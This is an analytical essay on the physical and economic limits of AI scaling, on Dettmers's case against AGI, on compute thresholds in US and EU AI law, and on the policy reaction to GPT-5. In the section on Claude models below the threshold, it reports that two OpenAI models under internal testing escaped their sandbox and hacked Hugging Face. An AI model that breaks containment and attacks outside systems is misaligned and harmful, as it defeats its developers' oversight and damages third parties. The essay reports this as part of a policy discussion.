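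Actual circuits erase more bits than they need to. As *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains, a processor can lose up to one bit per logic gate in each cycle. When an AND gate outputs 0, any of three pairs of inputs could have produced it, and the output doesn't show which. If an operation erased 1,000 bits, the H100 would use only about 120,000 times the minimum energy for that design. A better circuit would erase fewer bits, which would lower the minimum. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run its steps backwards, could in principle use less energy than Landauer's bound for an ordinary operation, though nobody has yet built one that could train a large model.

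The energy needed to move data limits chips long before they reach the bound. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that a 16-bit operation uses about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) and that reading one bit from main memory uses about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. Forethought cites an estimate that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times as efficient, but they would still be more than 10,000 times less efficient than its estimate of the physical limit.

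### Power, chips, data and latency up to 2030

Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, when the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | What a developer might have by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts, spread over several American sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
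| Chips | The equivalent of 20 million to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Up to nine months of steps that chips must do in order | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that the run was probably feasible and that power would be the first limit it reached. The run would need about 6 gigawatts, over 200 times the 27 megawatts Meta needed to train Llama 3.1 in 2024. New power stations would be affordable, since even in 2030 power would add only about 40% to the price of the chips, but connecting them to the grid is slow. A new transmission line takes about ten years in the United States, and new power plants had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection.

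Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to two million H100s. The 2024 study had projected that Nvidia would ship at most that many H100s in a whole year.

However, 2.5-fold annual growth in chips can't support fourfold annual growth in training runs indefinitely. After four years, a developer's largest run would need more than six times its original share of the world's new chips, or would have to last much longer. The largest runs already seem to have fallen behind fourfold growth, which would have taken them from Llama 3.1's level to about 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026. If they have only recently passed 10²⁶ FLOP, the shift to reinforcement learning is a more likely reason than a shortage of chips.

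Adding power has become harder as data centres have grown. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, xAI built a cluster of over 100,000 chips in 122 days, while Meta expects a site of more than 1.5 gigawatts to take four or five years. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* puts the total capacity of American AI data centres at about 5 gigawatts, and Epoch AI expects the largest single training run of 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts.

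Money may limit the growth of AI computing before electricity does. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would cost $200 billion. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still described continuing the trend as feasible, but listed a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons it might end.

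### Why adding chips eventually stops helping

Even a developer with unlimited money and electricity would gain less and less from each additional chip, because the chips have to exchange results. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) worked out when this would start to matter.

Most of the work in training is multiplying large tables of numbers. An H100 can do about 299 multiplications in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its memory, so it has to use each number many times to stay busy. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 tables takes a billion multiplications, and the chip moves three million numbers, or one for every 333 multiplications. With 8-bit numbers, which take up one byte each, that is enough to keep it busy. If the tables are only 100 by 100, the chip moves one number for every 33 multiplications and spends almost nine tenths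 of its time waiting for data.

Spreading a training run over more chips gives each chip smaller tables of numbers to multiply, and the links between chips are even slower than memory. Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main assumptions, a three-month run on H100s begins to lose much of its efficiency at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers can do larger runs, but they waste a growing share of the computing power they pay for.

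A stricter limit comes from steps that chips can't do at the same time. A model must finish adjusting its parameters after one batch of text before it can begin the next, and within a batch, the text passes through the model's layers in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider a model with 100 blocks of layers, where each block needs four multiplications in sequence. Each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication, so a batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips the developer has.

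A three-month training run has time for about 2.2 billion batches, or 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens at four million tokens per batch. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter implies a model with about 430 trillion parameters. Training it at six operations per parameter per token would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The speed of light means some delay will always remain, but the other numbers in this calculation can change. The limit grows with the square of the training time, so a six-month run could be four times as large as a three-month one. Cutting the delay to a tenth would raise the limit a hundredfold. Larger batches would also help, up to the "critical batch size", beyond which additional text barely improves each adjustment. Nobody knows how quickly that size grows as models improve. If it grows as fast as measurements by DeepSeek suggest, the point where efficiency falls moves from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 ×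 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think this is rather optimistic, but the 150,000-fold difference shows how much the limit depends on the training method. They also calculate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices, so developers could well run out of money before they reach the limit.

### Dettmers's case that AGI will not happen

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers argued from the physics of chips that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do everything people can, would never arrive and that superintelligence was "a fantasy". Dettmers, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is known for methods that let large models run in less memory.

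Dettmers argues that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but that moving data improves more slowly because a larger memory has to lie further from the circuits that use it. Memory already takes up almost all the area of a modern chip. Dettmers adds that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most models, reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers could add only once. For example, they moved from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit, but they can halve the number of bits only twice more.

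Dettmers then claims that steady progress in any field requires exponentially growing resources. As long as chips improved exponentially, developers could get steady progress at a roughly steady cost. Without better chips, the cost grows exponentially, which would leave "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling". Dettmers thinks a superintelligence could not escape this because the transformer, the design behind most language models, is already close to the best that physics allows. Dettmers also argues that AGI would have to do physical work, and that collecting the data to train robots is too expensive.

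Only the part of Dettmers's argument about distance and memory rests directly on physics, and it doesn't establish how much better a computer could become. The rest is a forecast about engineering and cost. Dettmers calls further scaling "physically infeasible", but argues this on the grounds that it would take too many resources.

Dettmers also argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not supply enough energy for two larger brains. Data centres don't have this restriction. The brain is better evidence against Dettmers's position, since it shows that physics allows general intelligence on very little power. A reader commenting on Dettmers's essay gave the brain's power use as about 40 watts. One H100 draws roughly 17 times that. Another reader objected that Dettmers had ignored analogue chips, which might be far more efficient than GPUs.

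Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, published a reply. Fu is also a vice-president at Together AI, which sells computing power and summarised the argument in its *Research POV* (2025). Fu pointed out that leading training runs often used only about 20% of their chips' theoretical speed. Fu also noted that the models of the time had been trained on older hardware, and that it was not yet known what clusters of more than 100,000 newer chips could do.

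The 20% figure is a weaker reply than it sounds, because perfect use of every chip would give at most a fivefold gain, which fourfold annual growth would use up in about 14 months. Fu's point about older hardware has held up better. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Huang said OpenAI's Astra model had reached AGI after training on 100,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. Huang sells those chips, and Dettmers would not accept the label for a system that does no physical work. But whether or not Astra is AGI, the mathematical proofs show that AI improved a great deal in 2026, although Dettmers had suggested that meaningful improvements might be over. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from new chips and how much from better algorithms. The forecast that scaling itself will end by late 2027 could still come true.

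Dettmers and Fu disagreed less about existing AI. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both urged people to use AI agents, and Dettmers has written that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. A person can evidently believe in a low ceiling on AI capability and still expect AI to change most office work.

### Arguments about rules and rivals

Dettmers argues that organisations that aim for superintelligence will lose to those that spread useful AI through the economy, as China is trying to do. The essay doesn't discuss regulation, but its conclusion suits anyone who thinks strict rules are unnecessary, because if superintelligence is impossible, a licence or a pause meant to prevent it has drawbacks but no benefits.

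Physics alone can't support that position. *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, correctly points out that any supposed superintelligence is subject to the physical limits of computation. But those limits would also apply to a machine a million times as capable as a person, so an opponent of strict rules needs to show that the limit is low. Even then, the argument would cover only rules about superintelligence, not rules about misuse of the agents that Dettmers already recommends to everyone.

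Export controls on AI chips are based on the belief that restricting a rival's access to computing hardware will limit its AI. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. This imposed limit holds back Chinese AI only if Chinese developers can't make up for worse chips by using more of them or making better ones.

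TBPN Digest's *Daniel Gross's 2024 AGI Predictions Scored Two Years Later* (2026) defends this belief by claiming that nobody has trained a leading model on chips from a manufacturing process older than 5 nanometres. Huawei's Ascend 910C comes from a 7-nanometre process, and training on it takes far more chips and energy. But GPT-4 is a counterexample to the claim, because OpenAI trained it on about 24,000 Nvidia A100s, which are also 7-nanometre chips.

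Older chips don't necessarily reach the data-movement limit sooner. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, A100s began to lose efficiency at about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly later than the newer H100s, because their memory and network connections are faster relative to their arithmetic speed. The "economic walls" TBPN Digest describes are therefore mostly a matter of cost, which a government may decide to pay. Export controls can still delay Chinese AI and make it more expensive, which may justify them.

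If Dettmers is right that the best chips have almost stopped improving, export controls will probably become less useful, because Chinese manufacturers can catch up. He already considers Huawei's chips good enough to run models, and thinks Chinese companies such as Moonshot have reached the frontier with few resources. Supporters of the controls have to assume that American chips will keep improving, or that China can't copy even the current ones.

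### The case for a very high limit

Other writers use physics to argue that the limit lies far above human ability. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, and computers can send signals with light, which is more than two million times as fast. Computers can also be as large as a warehouse because they don't have to fit inside a skull. Machines therefore have room for far more computation than brains do, though these comparisons don't show how to turn that computation into intelligence.

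Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that effective compute could grow to roughly 10²³ times today's level. Effective compute is the number of operations adjusted for how well the software uses them. In its estimate, three gains together produce this growth: chips could become about a million times as efficient, the energy going to AI chips on Earth could rise about 300,000-fold, and better software could add a factor of a trillion. The energy figure assumes that AI's share of electricity grows a hundredfold and that solar power multiplies the world's energy supply by 3,000.

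The software estimate is the largest of the three and the least certain, because it depends on guesses about how much better an algorithm could learn than a brain does. Forethought presents the whole calculation as a rough note and warns that progress could slow long before it reaches any physical limit. A government that treated the figure as a forecast would make the opposite mistake from Dettmers, by assuming that progress will continue until it reaches the limit.

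### From operations to ability

A physical limit on operations prevents AI from reaching an ability only if that ability needs more operations than the limit allows. The human brain suggests that general intelligence needs fairly few. Forethought puts a lifetime of human learning at about 10²⁴ operations. The largest training runs already use more than 100 times as many, and a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, where data movement becomes a serious problem, would use 20,000 times as many. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that a trained human-level AI could probably run on a single gaming GPU. Estimates of what a brain computes could be wrong by a large factor, but if they are even roughly right, current AI is held back more by its algorithms than by a shortage of operations.

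Better algorithms also let a fixed number of operations do more, so ability could keep rising for years after training runs stopped growing. These gains must eventually end, because any given task has a best possible algorithm. Dettmers believes the transformer is close to that limit, but the argument is about how efficiently it uses a chip. A model that uses its chips perfectly may still need far more examples than a child does.

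Physics sets a firm limit on what an AI can do with a method that has a known minimum number of steps. A common kind of encryption uses 256-bit keys, so trying every key means testing 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possibilities. Even if a conventional computer erased only one bit per key, Landauer's bound implies that the search would take more energy than the sun gives off in 10²² years. No AI could break the encryption this way, however intelligent it was, but an AI could still look for a mistake in the software that stores the key.

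## Laws that treat training compute as a proxy for danger

Since 2023 the United States, the European Union and several American states have set training compute thresholds, although nobody knows how little compute it takes to train a model that can break into a bank or help someone culture a virus. Each threshold involves a claim about the limits of smaller models, because exempting them means assuming that they can't do the harm the rule is meant to prevent, or are too unlikely to do it to be worth checking. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes the aim of these rules as separating AI systems that could be dangerous from those that can't be.

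### Where governments drew the line

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Tell the government about the training run, the security of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests | Revoked by President Trump in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks to society, report serious incidents, guard against theft | Duties in force since August 2025 |
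| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations and, for the safety framework, $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |

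The executive order was aimed at future models, since no publicly known model had used 10²⁶ operations in training when the order came out. It also set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Its drafters evidently thought that the amount of compute needed to make a model dangerous depends on its training data.

In the EU, crossing the threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer can try to rebut this by showing that the model is harmless. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users. The law therefore uses the threshold to assign the burden of proof, and relies only on a weak claim that compute limits what a model can do.

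California relies more on the compute threshold. Under SB 53, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer is not a "frontier model", and no official can declare it one. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he warned that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold but places lighter requirements on developers.

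New York's legislature tried to close one gap with the bill it passed in June 2025. Under that bill, a model distilled from a frontier model could also count as a frontier model if its own training cost more than $5 million, however few operations that training took. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act closer to SB 53. Illinois has since become the third state with such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

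### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that more compute lowers a model's loss, that lower loss tends to make the model more capable, and that greater capability increases the potential for harm. A more capable model is more useful to criminals, and more people rely on it, so its failures matter more. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for risk.

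Developers can calculate before training begins whether a model will cross a compute threshold, whereas they can't test for dangerous abilities until they have a model to test. This is a major advantage of using compute. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations a week, so 40,000 of them would take about 13 weeks to reach 10²⁶ operations. A company that books that many chips for that long knows it will cross a threshold set at that level, and whoever rents out the chips can confirm it without seeing the model. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

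Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve as a first filter. Regulators would use it to choose which models to examine, and the examination would determine what precautions the developer must take. They also think that most rules about AI should not depend on compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) takes a similar view. It accepts much of the criticism but explains that laws keep using compute because it is an easy and early way to identify possible problems.

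False alarms are acceptable in a first filter, because the regulator can dismiss them after a closer look. Misses are worse, because nobody looks at a model that the filter lets through. The case for using a compute threshold as a first filter therefore depends on the claim that models below it are safe.

### Ability gained without more training compute

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, disputed that claim in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes fixed thresholds shortsighted. The survey also lists three ways to increase capability without crossing a threshold: letting a model compute for longer when it answers, distilling a stronger model, and fine-tuning an existing one, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used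 in pretraining.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the purpose of thresholds, which is only to identify models that need a closer look. But some of their figures support her argument. They recommended counting only pretraining compute because fine-tuning used so little, yet they cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining could raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. By those estimates, a model pretrained with 10²⁵ operations could perform like one pretrained with up to 2 × 10²⁶, twice the American threshold.

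Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its law, before developers began relying so heavily on reinforcement learning and synthetic data. The AI Act's explanatory text counts the compute used for all work meant to improve a model before its release, including generating synthetic data. SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for later changes such as reinforcement learning. These definitions are broader than the one Heim and Koessler proposed, but regulators still have to decide, for example, how much of a teacher model's compute to count toward its student's total.

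Ord's objection is harder to fix with a better definition, because it concerns compute that the user spends after training is over. He offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective training compute = pretraining compute + 0.7 × extra compute at the time of use

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is at a hundredth of the American threshold. If a user lets it use 10,000 times as much compute as usual on a problem, that adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude, so it performs like a model trained with about 10²⁷ operations. By the same rule, about 700 times the usual compute would be enough to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations.

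Few people would pay for this much extra compute on every question. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 10,000 times the compute costs $100, which is far too much for a popular chatbot but very little for a criminal who wants to get into one particular bank. The threshold could therefore be a good guide to how a model behaves in nearly all its uses but fail to predict its behavior in the few that matter.

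When Ord wrote this in early 2025, he noted that many methods of using extra compute reached a plateau beyond which more compute didn't help, so a model as old as GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. He expected developers to raise these plateaus quickly, and Tillman (2026) describes this happening in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*. Extra compute once helped a model only up to the largest amount it had used on a single task during training, but some recent models keep improving well beyond that. Ord's rule is still only a rough average, because long computation helps much more with mathematics and programming, where a model can check its answers, than with tasks that depend on a fact it never learned.

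### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms weaken a threshold even if nobody tries to get round it. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, an ability that once took C₀ operations takes

C = C₀/gᵗ

after *t* years. The size of *g* is therefore crucial. To estimate it, researchers must compare models from different years, which is difficult because developers stop using most tests once models score close to full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked many tests together so that they could place models and tests on a single scale, even where two models had never taken the same test. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. An earlier estimate, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses, was about threefold.

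At the sixfold rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations to train when the executive order came out would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. After three years it would take 10²⁶/216, or about 4.6 × 10²³, which is less than a twentieth of even the EU's threshold. The developer would then need fewer than 200 A100s instead of 40,000 over the same 13 weeks, and could run them unnoticed in an ordinary data centre. At the threefold rate, the ability would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations after three years, which is also below the EU's threshold.

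Training also gets cheaper because chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the increase in operations per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. Together with sixfold annual gains in efficiency, this would cut the cost of reaching a given ability by a factor of about 475 in three years, so a $100 million training run would cost about $210,000. Universities that a threshold exempted because they could not afford to train dangerous models would then be able to afford it, and would still be exempt.

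This calculation probably overstates how quickly small developers catch up. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some new algorithms help a lot in large training runs but hardly at all in small ones. A sixfold gain measured at 10²⁶ operations may be much smaller at 10²³. Some models trained with little compute owe their ability to distillation, so their training compute leaves out what someone else used to train the teacher model. Also, *g* is an average over many tests, so the compute needed for the one ability a regulator fears, such as designing a pathogen, may fall faster or slower.

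As training budgets grow, more models cross the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that about 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306, and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶. A fixed threshold can thus end up covering more and more models that are ordinary by then, while missing exceptional ones trained efficiently enough to stay below it.

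### Claude models below the threshold

In his 4 December 2026 article considering a cap based on pretraining loss, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had typically overestimated the models' training compute. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, but called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

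IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, added that some of the models took considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. The figures include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), so leaving out that stage doesn't explain why they are low. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on that post, pointed out that "most" allows for exceptions and guessed that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10²⁶ FLOPs.

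These figures are strong evidence that 10²⁶ doesn't separate leading models from the rest. They don't prove that a dangerous model went unregulated, since a model can lead the field at mathematics or coding without being able to cause a catastrophe. But the threshold was supposed to ensure that someone checked whether leading models were dangerous.

McCandlish went further and blamed one such escape on reliance on the threshold. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident triggered no duty under the law and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

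Compute may not have been the main reason, though. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, which could refer to the amount of harm. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that companies generally have to report a loss of control only if it leads to injuries or damage. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, a different change from McCandlish's. If the law's definition of an incident was the obstacle, a lower compute threshold alone would not have helped.

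### Other ways to reach these models

The EU's rules cover any Claude model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and the Commission can designate one trained with fewer. Under SB 53, a company such as Anthropic becomes a frontier developer by training a single model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If it has enough revenue, it must also publish a safety framework, but the framework only has to cover models above that threshold. The company can include its other models voluntarily. Computer crime laws apply regardless of a model's size, but mostly after the damage is done.

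Anthropic proposes to fix the compute threshold by lowering it. The company supported 10²⁶ operations as a starting point when California was debating SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals and so has more models between the two thresholds. The lower threshold would cover the models that Kaplan described, unless some took less than 10²⁵ operations, but the fix would be temporary. At sixfold gains a year, training efficiency improves tenfold in about 15 months, so 10²⁵ operations in June 2026 could produce a model roughly as capable as 10²⁶ could in early 2025.

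A law could instead adjust for efficiency automatically by setting its threshold in effective compute, which Heim and Koessler consider a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ operations three years after the base year. If efficiency has doubled each year, the model's effective compute is 8 × 10²⁵, which falls below a threshold of 10²⁶. If efficiency has grown sixfold each year, its effective compute is about 2 × 10²⁷, far above the threshold. Both rates are within the range of published estimates, so developers and regulators could easily disagree about whether the law covers the model.

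Ord suggests two thresholds. One would cover every model above 10²⁶ operations of pretraining, and a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, would cover models whose later training lets them use long computation well. He admits this would make the rules more complicated and the boundaries less clear. The lower threshold would also cover a large share of current models, since most leading developers now train their models to reason at length.

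*Beyond Training* (2026) argues for keeping training compute as an initial screen and adding rules that apply when a model is used. For example, a company that runs its own model could look more closely at a customer who uses 10,000 times the usual compute to break into a network. This check can't work for a model that people download and run on their own chips. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that criminals may turn to such models as extra computation narrows the gap between downloadable models and the best closed ones.

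The most direct fix is to regulate models by what they can do. McCandlish wants rules to consider models' actual abilities and how much AI is speeding up research. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with tests of ability, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used. If either high compute or a worrying test result could bring a model under the law, an efficient small model would no longer escape just because of its size. However, someone would have to test many more models, and Tillman warns that tests are becoming less reliable. If a model keeps improving with more computation than the testers can afford, they learn only what it can do on their budget.

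Some existing laws anticipate such changes. The European Commission can amend its threshold as algorithms and chips improve, without a new law. In California only the legislature can change the threshold, but SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, four weeks after Kaplan's disclosure. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the choice of which companies the law should cover to be among those that shape California's management of AI risk for years.

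## GPT-5 and the White House in August 2025

Officials can change how they talk about AI in days, far faster than the months or years legislatures take to revise a compute threshold. OpenAI released GPT-5 on Thursday, 7 August 2025, and it disappointed many users. By Saturday David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Soon afterwards, Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) reported in the *Financial Times* article *Is AI hitting a wall?* that suspicions of a slowdown were starting to affect American trade and technology policy.

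### What people expected and what they got

GPT-4 impressed people in March 2023, and they expected its successor to be a much larger model and another big jump. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* recounts that the project strained OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024, that Sam Altman offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap in February 2025, and that he announced a further delay in April. Vandenbroeck writes in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* that Altman compared his company's work to the Manhattan Project in July 2025. The day before the launch, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in *Star Wars*.

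OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called GPT‑5 "a significant leap in intelligence". The system combined a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. According to Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, it was not much larger than its predecessors. *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI could have built another giant model but lacked the chips to offer it to everyone who wanted it, so the company tried to keep running costs down.

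Critics treated GPT-5 as a test of scaling. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of AI, told the *Financial Times* that GPT-5 had been the icon of the attempt to reach AGI by scaling, "and it didn't work". If Altman's account is right, OpenAI had not run that test. Heikkilä and colleagues cite estimates that training took hundreds of thousands of chips, which would make GPT-5 a fairer test of scaling. But the number of chips alone doesn't determine how much computing went into the model, because a company can use them for a shorter time or for several models.

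The launch went badly. The router malfunctioned, OpenAI withdrew older models that people liked, and users shared pictures of elementary mistakes, such as a wrongly labelled map of the United States. Marcus noted that on the betting site Polymarket, the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. But that bet was about OpenAI's position among its rivals, so the odds would have fallen just as far if every company had been improving quickly and Google had been slightly ahead.

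GPT-5's test results were better than its reception. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that GPT-5 topped two widely used rankings, though usually by only a few percentage points. It scored 9.9% on a set of visual puzzles, behind xAI's Grok 4 at 16%.

### The measurements available that month

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* attributes much of the disappointment with GPT-5 to reviewers comparing it with rivals only a few months old, when they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. Some tests also left little room for improvement. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, so no later model could repeat that gain.

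METR's time horizon avoids this problem because it has no maximum score. METR records how long each programming task takes a human expert, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. By this measure, GPT-3's time horizon was nine seconds, GPT-4's was five minutes, and GPT-5's was two hours and 17 minutes.

The horizon therefore grew 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which looks like a slight slowdown. But the first gap lasted 34 months and the second only 29. If the horizon grows by a factor *r* in *m* months, its doubling time is

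m / log₂ r

This gives 6.7 months for the earlier period and 6.1 months for the later one, so on this measure progress had become slightly faster.

The measure is limited mostly to programming, and METR published research that same month showing that code that passes automatic tests often needs more work before anyone can use it. The estimates are also imprecise. METR put the horizon of a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, which was again on the trend, but with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

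The sceptics were partly right about pretraining, since OpenAI's loss was almost flat in August 2025. Outsiders could not know this, but they could see that capability was still rising.

GPT-5 disappointed some users, but OpenAI itself had become more cautious about the risk of biological weapons. At launch it applied its stronger biological safeguards to the reasoning model, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

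### What Sacks wrote

Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces Sacks's whole post. Sacks argued against the forecast that the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and quickly become a superintelligence. He pointed out that the leading models scored about the same on tests, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were developing different strengths.

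He called the situation "Goldilocks" because five American companies were competing, none held all the power, and cheap open models offered most of the ability of the best ones. People still had to give models their goals and check their work, so he considered predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

Sacks wrote that the leading companies' models were showing "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance", and he warned that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". He did not mention GPT-5 by name or say that progress had stopped. He also did not name any level of ability that AI could not pass, so the post contains no limit claim.

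His evidence suggests that no company's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, since rivals probably could not have kept overtaking a company whose AI had. But similar scores show only that the companies were close together, not how fast they were improving. Someone who expected a rapid take-off in 2027 would also have expected close competition in 2025, so the post is better evidence that a take-off had not begun than that one would never happen.

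### How the qualifications disappeared

Other people drew stronger conclusions than Sacks, treating his observation that no take-off had happened so far as a reason to stop worrying about one. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, wrote that people in Washington who barely used AI were asking him what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". Heikkilä and colleagues reported that analysts thought Washington no longer considered AGI a risk.

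Krishnan's claim was about timing, and a delay is not a hard limit. The same confusion arose over *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI surpasses people in 2027 and may then kill them. Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* describes Krishnan's anger when one of the scenario's creators moved the date back. A government would still have to prepare for a danger expected in 2032 instead of 2027, though it might reasonably do so more slowly.

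### Slower progress as a case for lighter regulation

An essay in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, explicitly draws policy conclusions from a claim about AI progress. It argues that research in every major field eventually brings diminishing returns and that AI is beginning to follow the same pattern, so governments should reject licences and limits on compute that assume accelerating progress. The essay attacks *AI 2027* and doesn't mention GPT-5. It expressly denies that AI has "hit a wall".

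Its technical argument comes from the economist Robin Hanson. The computing power that tasks need varies enormously and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Exponential growth in computing power moves AI along this curve at a steady speed. Six equal steps along the curve, each one standard deviation wide, bring roughly 2%, 14%, 34%, 34%, 14% and 2% of tasks within reach, so progress speeds up and then slows down.

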